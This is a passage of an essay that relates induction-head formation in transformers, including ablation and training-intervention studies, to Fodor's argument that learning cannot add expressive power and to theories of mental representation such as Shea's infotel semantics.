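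Few-shot learning developed even in the model that rarely copied. Şahin and colleagues tested it and the ordinary model on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than finding it in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the one that rarely copied. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. Without those cases, accuracy was 15.1% for the ordinary model and 22.1% for the one that rarely copied. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads formed in both.

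Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the in-context learning score using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to be mostly in copying, which strongly affects the average because text repeats itself so much.

This makes the stepping-stone idea less likely but doesn't quite refute it, because one strong prefix-matching head survived and might have been enough. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms. The main results come from one run of each kind, although two more runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

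In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short random sequences, each repeated once, into the early training text of models with up to a billion weights. This strengthened the induction heads but didn't reliably improve few-shot learning. On standard benchmarks, the models with this extra copying practice scored about the same as those trained only on natural text. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the best billion-weight model was the one trained only on natural text.

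Sabry and Belz found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads. They also cite Crosbie and Shutova, who reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks by removing a small fraction of induction heads. Neither result settles whether the loss of induction itself caused these drops, because some of the removed heads may also have carried task information. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap.

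A single head may not account for much, even in plain copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes tests on eight small open models, all of which had a head with a prefix-matching score above 0.86. Removing the strongest such head clearly reduced copying in three models but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer did at least as much damage.

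### What the causal evidence supports

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, used induction heads as a test case for causal claims. They point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. A network could acquire an ability in some other way and come to depend on induction heads later. For evidence about development, they look to the smeared-key experiment, because it changed whether and when the circuit could form, and the improvement changed with it.

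That distinction is useful for the philosophical question of how an ability arises. But the smeared-key experiment measured the in-context learning score, so it supports a causal claim about that score, not about few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues also intervened during training and found that a model can learn few-shot tasks without the usual burst of induction heads.

Early in training, a transformer with at least two attention layers learns to use an earlier occurrence of a pair of tokens to predict the second token when the first reappears, whatever the tokens are. Before this, the earlier occurrence doesn't improve its predictions. The change takes up a small part of training, although Barez and colleagues note that gradual changes in many heads can add up to a sharp jump. In small models without feed-forward networks, induction heads produce nearly all of the resulting rise in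 the in-context learning score. Nobody has established their share in the largest models.

After the phase change, the network uses a relation it made no use of before, "this token followed the current one last time", and it does so for almost any token. An argument that the network gains new representational capacity here has to be about this matching and copying, and it would be a mistake to describe the phase change as the moment when a language model becomes able to learn from examples.

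## The view that training only selects from a fixed range

Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that learning never lets a learner express anything that it could not already express. This implies that a network gains less in the phase change than it seems to. Fodor was writing about people, especially children, but a version of his argument for neural networks is in some ways easier to defend than the original.

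### Fodor's argument

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, introduce the argument with a standard type of psychology experiment. The experimenter picks a concept, gives it a made-up name such as "flurg", and asks a volunteer to sort cards into those that are flurg and those that aren't, telling her whether each answer is right. Suppose "flurg" means green. The volunteer may first guess that it means circular, then drop that guess when the experimenter says a red circle isn't flurg. Eventually she settles on green and sorts every card correctly.

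She has learned what "flurg" means. But she could not have made the winning guess, or seen that the evidence favoured it, unless she could already think of cards as green. Fodor thought that all concept learning has this structure:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. To form the right hypothesis, the learner has to represent what the concept applies to.
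3. So the learner must already have the concept, or have simpler concepts from which to compose it.
4. Either way, the learner could already express it. Learning therefore can't add expressive power.

Fodor defended step 1 by comparing learning with other ways of getting a concept. A blow to the head, a pill or an operation might leave someone with a new concept, but nobody would call that learning, because none of these is evidence about what the concept applies to. He thought hypothesis testing was the only process anyone had proposed in which experience serves as evidence.

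Rule and Piantadosi illustrate step 4 with an example similar to the pocket calculator. No program written in Python enables Python to express more. They also give a statistical version, in which a Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a probability. Evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from one in a million to near certainty, but it can't add a hypothesis to the set. Fodor called this "belief fixation", meaning that the learner only changes its mind about which of its concepts fits the evidence.

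### How the argument changed between 1975 and 2008

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor drew a conclusion about expressive power but left unclear whether composing a new concept out of old ones counts as learning it. In 1981 he allowed that it might, since a complex concept such as BIG BLACK CAT could exist at first only as a hypothesis and become available to memory and reasoning once the evidence supported it.

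That made it important to know how many concepts are complex, and Fodor thought very few were. His evidence was that attempts to define everyday words keep failing. The verb "paint", for example, can't mean "cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint without painting them. Adding that a person must do it on purpose doesn't fix the definition. Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If "paint" has no definition, then the concept isn't composed of simpler ones, and by step 3 nobody can have learned it. Radical concept nativism extends this conclusion to nearly every word, including "carburetor". Fodor ended the 1981 paper by admitting that he wasn't convinced himself.

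Fodor later decided that he didn't need the claim about definitions. He explained why at a conference symposium, transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. His example of a word with a definition was "bachelor". To learn that it means an unmarried man, a person has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about that already has the concept. He inferred that people can't learn even definable concepts. His book *LOT 2* (2008) repeats the argument with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and concludes that the notion of concept learning is confused.

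By then Fodor no longer concluded that unlearned concepts must be innate. *LOT 2* proposes that people acquire concepts in two stages. A child first learns a stereotype, such as what a typical dog looks like, by ordinary inference from examples. Then a brain process that involves no inference, and that psychology can't describe, turns the stereotype into a concept that responds reliably to dogs. Fodor suggested picturing a landscape of attractors, in which a stereotype that gets close enough to one turns into the corresponding concept. The child has then acquired DOG without learning it. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called this an "obscure mysticism" about how people attain concepts.

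Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer the 2008 argument with the example of a dancer who missed the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches her classmates, forms an incomplete idea of the sequence of moves, then watches again and corrects it. Eventually she notices the one move she had left out, and is confident of the whole sequence before she has put it together in her mind. She does all the testing before she has the finished concept, so she doesn't need the concept to test it.

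This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can learn a complex concept. It doesn't affect the 1975 claim about expressive power, because the dancer could already represent every move and put moves in order. Margolis and Laurence treat primitive concepts separately. The 1975 claim also matters most for neural networks, since it doesn't depend on how words or definitions work.

### Weight settings as the fixed range

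While explaining Fodor's position, which they later reject, Rule and Piantadosi say that a neural network's possible weights were there from the start. They treat each weight setting as a different hypothesis about how to get from the data to a judgment, so training only moves the network from one existing hypothesis to another.

Let $\Theta$ be the set of all weight settings that a particular transformer can have. Gradient descent starts at one member of the set, and every update leads to another:

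$$\theta_0,\ \theta_1,\ \dots,\ \theta_T\in\Theta$$

Training updates don't add weights, heads or layers, so they can't take a model outside the set of models its architecture allows. If each weight takes up 32 bits, a model with 13 million weights has at most $2^{416{,}000{,}000}$ settings, which is about 125 million digits long. The developers fixed this range when they chose the architecture.

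Some of the possible weight settings of a two-layer transformer contain an induction circuit. In principle, an engineer could enter one of these settings before training, and the model would continue A B C A with B without having processed any text. According to the selection view, training brings the network to such a setting but doesn't make the setting possible.

One-layer models seem to support this view. They formed induction heads only when Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture by adding smeared keys. More training would not have helped ordinary one-layer models, because no setting of their parameters produces an induction head.

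These results are strong evidence that the architecture limits what training can produce, but weaker evidence that training only selects from a fixed range. Şahin and colleagues kept the architecture the same but changed which tokens counted towards the loss, and the resulting model mostly failed to copy. A defender of the selection view can reply that a different loss leads to a different member of the same set. But someone who thinks training builds the circuit can also accept both results, because the architecture can limit what training builds.

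### Rey, Carey and Turing on what stays fixed

A trained network can do things that the untrained one could not, so if its expressive range never grows, something else must. Georges Rey, who defends Fodor on this point, distinguishes two kinds of expressive power in *Innate and Learned*. "Semantic" expressive power covers everything a mind could express with its primitives and its ways of combining them, while "functioning psychological" expressive power covers the concepts it can now use in its thinking. Rey concludes that learning can increase the functioning kind without changing the semantic kind, so a concept can be both innate and learned. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent of semantic power is expressive range, and the nearest equivalent of functioning power is current ability.

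Carey thinks only the functioning kind matters, and her reason bears on Fodor's step 1. If learning is a choice among hypotheses, the learner can choose only among those it can currently entertain. A concept that a child will have after ten more years of development isn't one of the child's options today, so its future availability can't explain how the child learns.

Rey's main argument against her is that evidence alone never rules out all but one hypothesis. He borrows this from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". A child who concludes that emeralds are green must therefore already favour GREEN over GRUE, and Rey thinks this requires the child to be able to express GREEN.

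The same problem arises for induction heads. Any amount of training text fits both the rule "copy what followed last time" and the rule "copy what followed last time, except in kinds of passage that never came up in training". Something other than the data has to favour the simpler rule.

The architecture is part of the explanation. A head uses the same query and key matrices at every position, so if it learns to match tokens near the start of a passage, it will tend to match them further on. This supports Rey's claim that a learner needs built-in preferences. But the shared matrices make one outcome easier to reach than others without representing the copying rule or any of its rivals, so a learner can favour a hypothesis without being able to express it.

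The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had considered much the same puzzle when he proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it. He expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so can't change. Turing agreed that these rules are fixed, but explained that learning changes rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which are only temporarily valid. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

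Turing doesn't develop his parallel with the US Constitution, but it fits a transformer well. The attention formula, the order of the layers and the method of updating the weights stay the same throughout training, like a constitution, while the entries in the matching table change, like ordinary laws. The Constitution allowed Congress to pass the laws of 1965 long before 1965, but that doesn't mean those laws were already in force. Rule and Piantadosi regard Turing's puzzle as essentially the same as Fodor's. Turing and Fodor both accepted that the basic rules are fixed, but they disagreed about whether this leaves anything worth calling learning.

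### Does a network test hypotheses?

Fodor's steps 1 and 2 describe a learner that represents the possible answers and compares them. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives a simple example. A friend has two bags of jellybeans. One holds a black, a red and two yellow jellybeans, and the other holds two yellow ones. The friend draws a yellow jellybean from one of the bags. The learner has both hypotheses in mind throughout and starts by giving each bag a probability of 50%. After the first draw, the learner should give the all-yellow bag 67%, and after two more yellow draws from the same bag (with each jellybean put back), 89%.

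At each step of gradient descent, the network has one setting of its weights. The algorithm doesn't keep a list of other settings with a probability for each, so settings that contain induction circuits play no part in the calculation at the start of training.

Weight settings are also poor candidates for hypotheses, because different settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer changes the setting but not the function. In a transformer with two layers of 12 heads, the previous-token head could be any of the 12 in the first layer and the induction head any of the 12 in the second, so one circuit has 144 possible arrangements. Counting each setting as a hypothesis would therefore count the same hypothesis many times.

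The psychologist Timothy Rogers made a similar point about a simpler network at the symposium in 2005. He and Jay McClelland trained it on facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Its weights started small and random, so it made roughly the same predictions about everything. Each time it was wrong, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly. The network's internal patterns for animals separated from those for plants, then the patterns for birds separated from those for fish and flowers from trees, and finally those for individual species separated. Rogers stressed that the network contained "no explicit hypotheses" about concepts.

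Perfors describes this difference as one between a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it can represent, and its explicit hypothesis space, which contains only the hypotheses it is considering. She compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper. The typewriter's latent space includes *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. Still, nobody can read, edit or burn a copy of the play until someone has typed one. Fodor's step 2 requires a hypothesis in the explicit space, since a learner can't test what it isn't considering. Before the phase change, the induction circuit is only in the latent space.

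So the argument from hypothesis testing doesn't apply to a transformer. A defender of the selection view can drop that argument and still claim that training only selects from a fixed range, because this claim never depended on hypotheses. The set $\Theta$ is the same size whether or not anything represents its members. Perfors agrees that a neural network's architecture and learning rules define a latent hypothesis space.

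Fodor could also have replied that if gradient descent doesn't test hypotheses, then it isn't learning, and networks acquire their circuits in some other way, as he argues in *LOT 2* that people acquire concepts. But the cases he contrasted with learning were being hit on the head and taking a pill, and gradient descent isn't much like those. Margolis and Laurence argue that there are many ways to acquire a concept that are neither hypothesis testing nor brute causation. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time forms the concept BLACK SWAN without testing anything, through perceptual processes that reliably reflect what is there.

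Carey's test for learning is whether a scientist can see the input as evidence relevant to the change it produces. Her example is an animal that becomes ill after eating a new food and then avoids it. The illness is evidence about the food, even though the animal doesn't compare hypotheses. Gradient descent passes this test when it forms induction heads. Repeated passages are evidence that copying will predict text well, and the model whose loss left out the repeated pairs mostly didn't learn to copy. This shows that training responds to evidence, but a process of selection could do that too.

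### Does the argument prove too much?

Without the hypotheses, all that remains of Fodor's argument is the claim that the range of possible settings is fixed. But this is true of everything. A typewriter has a fixed range of possible documents, and a brain, as a physical object, has a fixed range of possible states. A fixed range doesn't show that nothing new ever arises, since people have written new things on typewriters.

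Perfors argues that no learner could go beyond a fixed range of hypotheses. If some process could add a hypothesis to a learner's latent space, it would have to follow rules, and those rules would define a larger space that already contained the hypothesis. The only exception would be hypotheses that appeared at random, for no reason, which is not what people mean by learning. She concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial".

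Her argument applies to networks that grow. A training program could start with a one-layer transformer and add a second layer whenever the loss stops falling. Training would then seem to widen the range, since an induction circuit would become possible once the second layer was added. But the program always included the instruction to add a layer, so a defender of the selection view could say that its range always included two-layer transformers. No experiment on a network could count against a view that allows this reasoning, because any change that researchers can explain will follow some rule.

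The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik described a version of the problem at the 2005 symposium. A collaborator who worked on machine learning had told her that everyone is a nativist unless they think people can learn anything logically possible. In his view, she and the nativists disagreed only about how much is innate. Gopnik accepted that any limit on the conclusions a learner can reach means that those conclusions were, in a sense, there from the beginning. But she thought this sense was much weaker than the one Fodor wanted. Fodor claimed that the learner already has the concept and uses it to form a hypothesis, which is a substantive claim about what is in a child's mind. Gradient descent doesn't fit this part of his argument.

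At the same symposium, Sourabh Niyogi suggested that the choice is a matter of perspective. He described learners who know only one kind of causal mechanism, and so have one concept for a causal verb, and others who know three. A developmental psychologist will say that the first group has one concept and the second has three, while a nativist will say that both have access to the entire space.

The difference between transformer architectures is more than a matter of perspective. No amount of training on any text would produce the induction circuit in a one-layer model, so it lacks the circuit in a stronger sense than an untrained two-layer model does. The selection view explains that difference, and it would have been a good guide for deciding in advance which models to search for induction heads.

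The fixed range explains much less about the changes within a single model during training. The range of a two-layer transformer also includes settings that predict "the" after every prompt, and settings that respond to the second A by repeating A instead of continuing with B. These settings existed before training in the same sense as the induction circuit. The fixed range therefore can't explain why the network learned the induction circuit, or why it could complete A B C A with B at the end of training but not at the beginning.

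## The view that training builds new representations

Laurence and Margolis restate Fodor's argument without mentioning hypothesis testing or learning. In their version, every concept is either innate or constructed from primitive concepts. Constructed concepts have parts, but concepts expressed by single words don't, so these must be innate. The fact that gradient descent doesn't test hypotheses is therefore no objection to this version. An answer needs a concept that is neither innate nor built from existing ones, and an explanation of how someone could acquire it.

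### New concepts without definitions

Laurence and Margolis argue that if having a concept means having a mental representation with a certain content, then acquiring the concept means getting into whatever state the correct theory of content describes. Nobody knows which theory is correct, so they use Fodor's own. According to Fodor, a person's DOG representation is about dogs because dogs reliably cause it, whatever the person believes about them.

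A representation of dogs needs something to keep it connected to dogs, which Laurence and Margolis call a sustaining mechanism. In their example, a child who sees a dog for the first time creates a new mental symbol and stores the animal's shape, movements and markings with it. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden property that makes them what they are. When she next sees a dog, its resemblance to the stored appearance activates the symbol. If something that looks like a dog turns out to be a realistic toy, she takes back her judgement that it is a dog, because a toy has the wrong insides.

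Experiments suggest that young children have both ingredients. Barbara Landau and her colleagues showed three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it "a dax" and asked whether other objects were daxes. The children accepted objects of the same shape 95% of the time and objects of a different shape 60% of the time. Gelman and Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds about a dog that had lost its blood and bones and one that had lost its fur. The children were more likely to think that losing the insides changed what the dog was or what it could do. Neither experiment followed children as they acquired a concept, and Laurence and Margolis call their own account "the barest sketch of a model".

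The child can add to the stored shape and markings, or discover that some are wrong, and still have the concept DOG, so they aren't its definition. Fodor himself pointed out that the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing that stars were holes in the heavens. So DOG depends on older representations for its connection to dogs, but it isn't made of them. It is a new primitive, which the child can combine with her other concepts to form thoughts she couldn't form before.

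### Distributed over what?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, accepts this reply but thinks it leaves Fodor's deepest assumption unchallenged. The child in the example starts with representations of shape and movement. Fodor assumed that whenever a psychological process produces a new representation, the step from the old representations to the new one must make sense in terms of what they represent. Shea calls this the assumption of explanation-by-content.

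The volunteer who learns the meaning of "flurg" fits the assumption, because she concludes that it means green from seeing that the cards that counted as flurg were green. A blow to the head doesn't fit, since nothing about the blow makes any particular concept a sensible result. Fodor grouped every process that fails the assumption with the blow to the head, and called the resulting concepts innate. Shea finds this understandable, because cognitive science owes much of its success to explaining behaviour as a series of steps that make sense given what people believe and want, so it was natural to expect the same of learning.

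He finds the same assumption in Fodor's attack on connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Connectionists say that their representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity across many units, rather than any single unit, stands for something. Fodor asked what the representations are distributed over and saw two possible answers.

Connectionism offers nothing new, whether the pattern for DOG is made up of neurons or of simpler representations. If it is made up of neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains implement thought, and every psychologist already accepts that they implement it somehow. If it is made up of simpler representations, with one unit standing for "has fur" and another for "barks", connectionism is the old project of defining concepts, which Fodor thought had failed.

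Shea answers that representations can be distributed over units that don't represent anything. These units do carry correlational information, meaning that their activity changes the probability of something else, as smoke changes the probability of fire. Such information is everywhere, and philosophers agree that it isn't enough for representation, although they disagree about what else is required.

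One of his examples is a colour-classification network by Laakso and Cottrell. They measured the light that a colour sample reflects at 12 wavelengths, scaled each reading to a number from 0 to 255 and wrote it as eight binary digits, which gave the network 96 input units. A reading of 211 becomes 11010011, and the eight units represent that amount of light as a group, though no single 1 represents anything by itself.

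If patterns in a network can represent even when their parts don't, the states whose content explains what the trained network does can differ from the items that explain how it came to have those states. Fodor assumed that they were the same, because in the computer models he had in mind, new symbols come from old symbols. In a neural network, the states with content can be patterns, while single units and their correlations explain how those patterns develop. Shea argues that this is still a psychological explanation, because it is about statistical learning and not the physical makeup of neurons.

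In a footnote, Laurence and Margolis deny that connectionism has any special advantage in answering Fodor, partly because some connectionist models build concepts out of smaller meaningful features. Shea agrees that some models do this, but his claim requires only that some other networks work differently. He thinks the same kind of development also happens outside networks, for example when infants learn to recognise faces.

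### NETtalk

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it to produce the sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. It had 203 input units for the letters, 80 hidden units, and 26 output units, most of which coded features of speech sounds, such as voicing. The weights started as small random numbers. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, the network got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not trained on, it got 78%.

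Early in training, the network produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for the vowel-consonant distinction in the hidden units of a trained network. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged the activity of each of the 80 hidden units, and they grouped the pairings with similar averages. The vowels separated completely from the consonants. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights but nearly the same grouping. A few hidden units had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once.

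According to Shea, the untrained hidden layer carried plenty of correlational information but represented nothing. Training divided the layer's possible activity patterns into a region for vowels and a region for consonants, and the output layer relied on that division to choose a sound. The letters were only causes that helped connect one region with vowels, as part of a sustaining mechanism. The network didn't define "vowel" as some complicated property of letter strings.

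NETtalk is a less clear example than Shea suggests, because the experimenters' code for the correct sounds already treated vowels and consonants differently. It gave vowels a height (high, medium or low) and consonants a type, such as stop or nasal. A defender of Fodor could say that Sejnowski and Rosenberg already had the distinction between vowels and consonants and supplied it to the network. Language models avoid this problem, because nobody labels which positions in the training text call for copying.

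### Two theories of content

Whether a state represents anything depends on the theory of content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes theories based on what a state correlates with or is caused by from theories based on how the system uses it. It reports a widespread belief that neither basis is enough alone. Shea therefore tests his examples against two theories.

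Fodor uses his asymmetric dependence theory to explain why the concept DOG means "dog" and not "dog, or cat at night", even though someone who sees a large cat on a dark night may take it for a dog. On his account, cats would not cause DOG if dogs didn't, but dogs would still cause it if cats never did. DOG is about dogs because its link with cats depends on its link with dogs, and not the other way round.

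Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, is a version of teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories make content depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. A function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected something for. Shea adds a requirement about information. A state correlates with many things, and its content is determined by the correlation that explains why evolution or training made the system behave as it does. In a trained network, a state represents whatever it had to track for the network to produce correct outputs.

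In NETtalk, infotel semantics gives a clear result, because tracking vowels helped the network choose correct sounds. Asymmetric dependence is harder to apply. The vowel region also correlates with certain letter shapes. Shea argues that this link depends on the link with vowels, since the network would not have learned to respond to those shapes if they hadn't helped it pick out vowels. But this argument is about how training would have gone. If we hold the weights fixed, the network would respond to the same letters even if English speakers began to pronounce them differently. On that reading, the link with vowels depends on the link with letters, and asymmetric dependence gives the opposite result.

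### The induction circuit before training

Shea doesn't discuss transformers, so applying his argument to the induction circuit goes beyond his claims. The obvious candidate for a new representation is the vector that a previous-token head writes at position 2 of A B C A, which encodes "the token before was A". This vector isn't a concept in Fodor's sense, because it isn't a component of complete thoughts. But Shea also recognizes representations that can be correct or incorrect without having meaningful parts. He calls these non-conceptual representations and thinks that Fodor's reasons for nativism apply equally to them.

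*Birth of a Transformer* shows that attention is nearly uniform before training, when the weights are random. A first-layer head at position 2 therefore mixes the first two tokens, A and B, about equally. The preceding token makes up about a third of the mixture at position 3 and about 2% at position 50. Activity at each position thus carries information about the preceding token, but no more than about any other token so far.

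An outside observer might be able to extract the information an induction head uses from an untrained transformer. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of a text from a network's internal states. Probes do surprisingly well on networks with random weights, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), so a successful probe doesn't show that the network represents the property. No part of the untrained transformer uses the information, and the head that will become the induction head spreads its attention evenly.

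*Birth of a Transformer* follows the formation of an induction head in a simplified two-layer model. In each artificial training sequence, certain trigger tokens always have the same successor, but the successors differ between sequences, so the model can predict them reliably only from earlier in the same sequence. The researchers froze most of the model at its random starting values and trained three matrices, which control previous-token attention in the first layer, matching in the second, and what the second-layer head adds to the prediction.

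The output matrix has to learn first. With uniform attention, the second-layer head receives an average of all the tokens so far. When A comes up again, B is certain to be in that average, while other tokens are there only by chance. This small surplus is enough for gradient descent to learn to predict B when B is present. Attending more closely to B then lowers the loss, so the matching matrix begins to learn. The previous-token attention sharpens next, because this makes the matches more reliable. When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the two attention matrices learned nothing during those steps.

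This is the kind of explanation Shea describes. It explains the circuit through correlations and their effect on the loss, and no step depends on what an earlier state represents. The vector for "the token before was A" came from a random matrix that the researchers never trained. Training produced a first-layer head that moves this vector to the right place and a second-layer head that uses it. In real transformers, training adjusts all the weights, so the vector would change too.

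*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a sharp change in a small model trained on a bare copying task. At step 120, no head scored noticeably as a previous-token head or an induction head. By step 200, the loss had dropped, the first-layer heads had become previous-token heads, and the second-layer heads had become induction heads.

### The induction circuit after training

Infotel semantics fits the trained circuit well. When token A recurs, the induction head searches the notes produced by an earlier head for one that matches A, then copies the token at that position, B. The copy is often correct because B followed A earlier in the text. If the notes had tracked the topic of the passage instead, the head would have matched the wrong position and the loss would not have fallen. Training kept these weights because the notes correlate with the preceding token, so that is what the notes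 represent.

The argument requires that later heads use the information that earlier heads write about the previous token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this in three models that use about a billion weights to process each token (one has about seven billion in total). It removed the eight or nine heads in each model that most clearly attended to the previous token. The share of repeated artificial sequences that the models continued correctly fell from 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% to zero, zero and 0.30%. Removing the same number of random heads did no harm in the first two models, but it cut the third model's score to 1.30%, so much of that model's loss may be unrelated to the previous-token information. All three models also copied very little to begin with. The evidence is better for small attention-only models, and Barez and colleagues caution that the mechanism becomes more complex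 in larger models with feed-forward networks.

Asymmetric dependence works better for the circuit than for NETtalk, because the note is about the text itself and not about how people pronounce it. Suppose for simplicity that "Barack" and "Obama" are single tokens. The note for "Barack" then occurs mostly at positions that hold "Obama", so it correlates with both "Obama" and a preceding "Barack". In a sequence of random tokens, only the correlation with a preceding "Barack" remains. The link with "Obama" therefore depends on the link with "Barack", and not the reverse. Researchers can run this comparison on a network but can only imagine it for a child.

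Some heads are a problem for the theory. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. That head produces a note when A was either one or two steps back. Neither of these links seems to depend on the other, so the note might mean "A was here recently", or it might have no definite content.

Infotel semantics also has difficulties, including how to put a representation's content into words. Shea thinks that newborns' tendency to look at face-like patterns has a content like "that's a face, look at it", which is part description and part instruction. The induction head's use of the note supports a similar mixture, such as "A came before this, so look here when A returns". Training rewards correct predictions, and the descriptive and instructive readings explain those equally well.

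The theory also makes content depend on history. An engineer could type the finished weights of an induction circuit into an untrained network, which would then complete A B C A with B. This resembles the philosophical thought experiment of Swampman, a creature that comes into being by accident and is physically identical to an ordinary person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that on classical teleosemantic theories his inner states lack content, because he has no evolutionary past to give them a function. It argues that learning or design can also supply one. The engineer's network might qualify by design, but a network that got the same weights from a random number generator would not, even though it would compute the same thing.

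Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a test that doesn't depend on a system's history. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to mop up spilled milk isn't exploiting that information. Roughly the same is true of an untrained transformer, which carries information about the preceding token but doesn't exploit it. The trained circuit seems to meet all four conditions, and its success on random tokens is good evidence of robustness. Yetman would also want evidence that altering the state changes behaviour in the appropriate way. Removing whole heads tests this only crudely.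 A more precise test would change the state so that it records C instead of A as the preceding token, then check whether the model continues from the wrong place.

The connection between the note and the preceding token can outlast the heads that first produced it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that the heads in the induction circuit change substantially during training. It scored heads on how selectively they perform induction, with 50 as the threshold. In one model, the two highest-scoring heads when the circuit formed fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Laurence and Margolis allow two people to have the same concept through different sustaining mechanisms, and in a transformer the mechanism can change within a single training run.

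### Acquired or learned?

A nativist can accept all this and still deny that the network learned anything. Fodor argued this way against Laurence and Margolis in 2008. He agreed that learning information about dogs might be enough to give someone the concept DOG, but denied that the person would have learned the concept that way. Someone could fall on his head, come to believe that the planets circle the Earth, and so become able to think about planets. He would have acquired the concept PLANET without learning it.

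Margolis and Laurence reply that a few flukes can't show that nobody ever learns a concept this way, just as penguins don't show that birds can't fly. They decline to define learning but list three typical marks of it. The change is a response to the environment, it happens in a system whose function is to respond in that way, and what the learner acquires is related in content to what the learner experienced.

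Gradient descent has the first two marks, since training text drives the changes and developers use the method to produce such changes. The third is awkward for Shea, because if learning has to connect the content of experience with the content of the result, a process he explains without appealing to content looks less like learning. He needs a criterion based on information rather than content.

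Shea finds an example in a theory of face recognition by the psychologists Morton and Johnson. Within half an hour of birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. They have had no chance to learn this, so the information behind it must come from evolution. The preference directs their eyes to faces, and a second system then learns to tell one person from another. An infant comes to recognise John by seeing John. If experience only triggered a concept already inside the infant, Shea argues, it would be an accident that John himself had to be there. On the learning account, he has to be there because the second system picks up the statistical features that distinguish his face from others. Shea counts this process as learning because it extracts information from the environment. He thinks Fodor was right that nothing in the contents of earlier representations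 explains such changes, but wrong to conclude that the results are innate.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied this data and found strong effects from how often pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat and how reliably the second token of a pair follows the first. These properties make copying a good way to predict text.

The parallel with John is still imperfect, because the infant has to learn from experience what John looks like, whereas a transformer gets the information about which token is one step back from the position information its designers supplied. It does learn from the text that pairs of tokens repeat, and so that a record of the preceding token is worth keeping and matching against. The nativist can therefore claim that part of the note's content was available before training, but not that anything in the network was using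 it.

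## The view that learning extends what a limited system can express

Fodor and most of his critics agree that acquiring a truly new concept would let a mind express something it previously could not. They disagree about whether learning can do this. Rule and Piantadosi think the question is misplaced for a mind with unlimited memory and time, because such a mind could already express everything. But real people have limited memory and time, and within those limits learning can add to what they can express.

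### Minds with nothing left to gain

Some systems can express more when a primitive is added. A simple logic can't express "every dog barks" until it has a symbol for "every". Turing-universal systems have no such gaps, because they can carry out any computation that any machine could, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be universal. In Rule 110, a row of black and white squares changes step by step, and each square's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With the right starting row, it can run any program.

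Rule and Piantadosi think human minds are universal too. Turing designed his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn universal systems, such as programming languages, and reason about how they behave. If the mind is a computation, then its concepts are computations, and a universal mind can already express all of them. So acquiring the concept FOX can't be what makes thoughts about foxes possible.

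A system that can run any computation may still be unable to express every concept. A universal machine could run any program for telling foxes from dogs, but on Fodor's own theory a representation is about foxes only because foxes reliably cause it, and no program guarantees that. Carey also holds that expressive power depends on a system's primitives as well as its rules for combining them, so acquiring DOG increases it if nobody can define DOG in terms of older concepts. Rule and Piantadosi say their argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of content, but it works only if concepts are nothing more than computations.

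### A limit of five symbols

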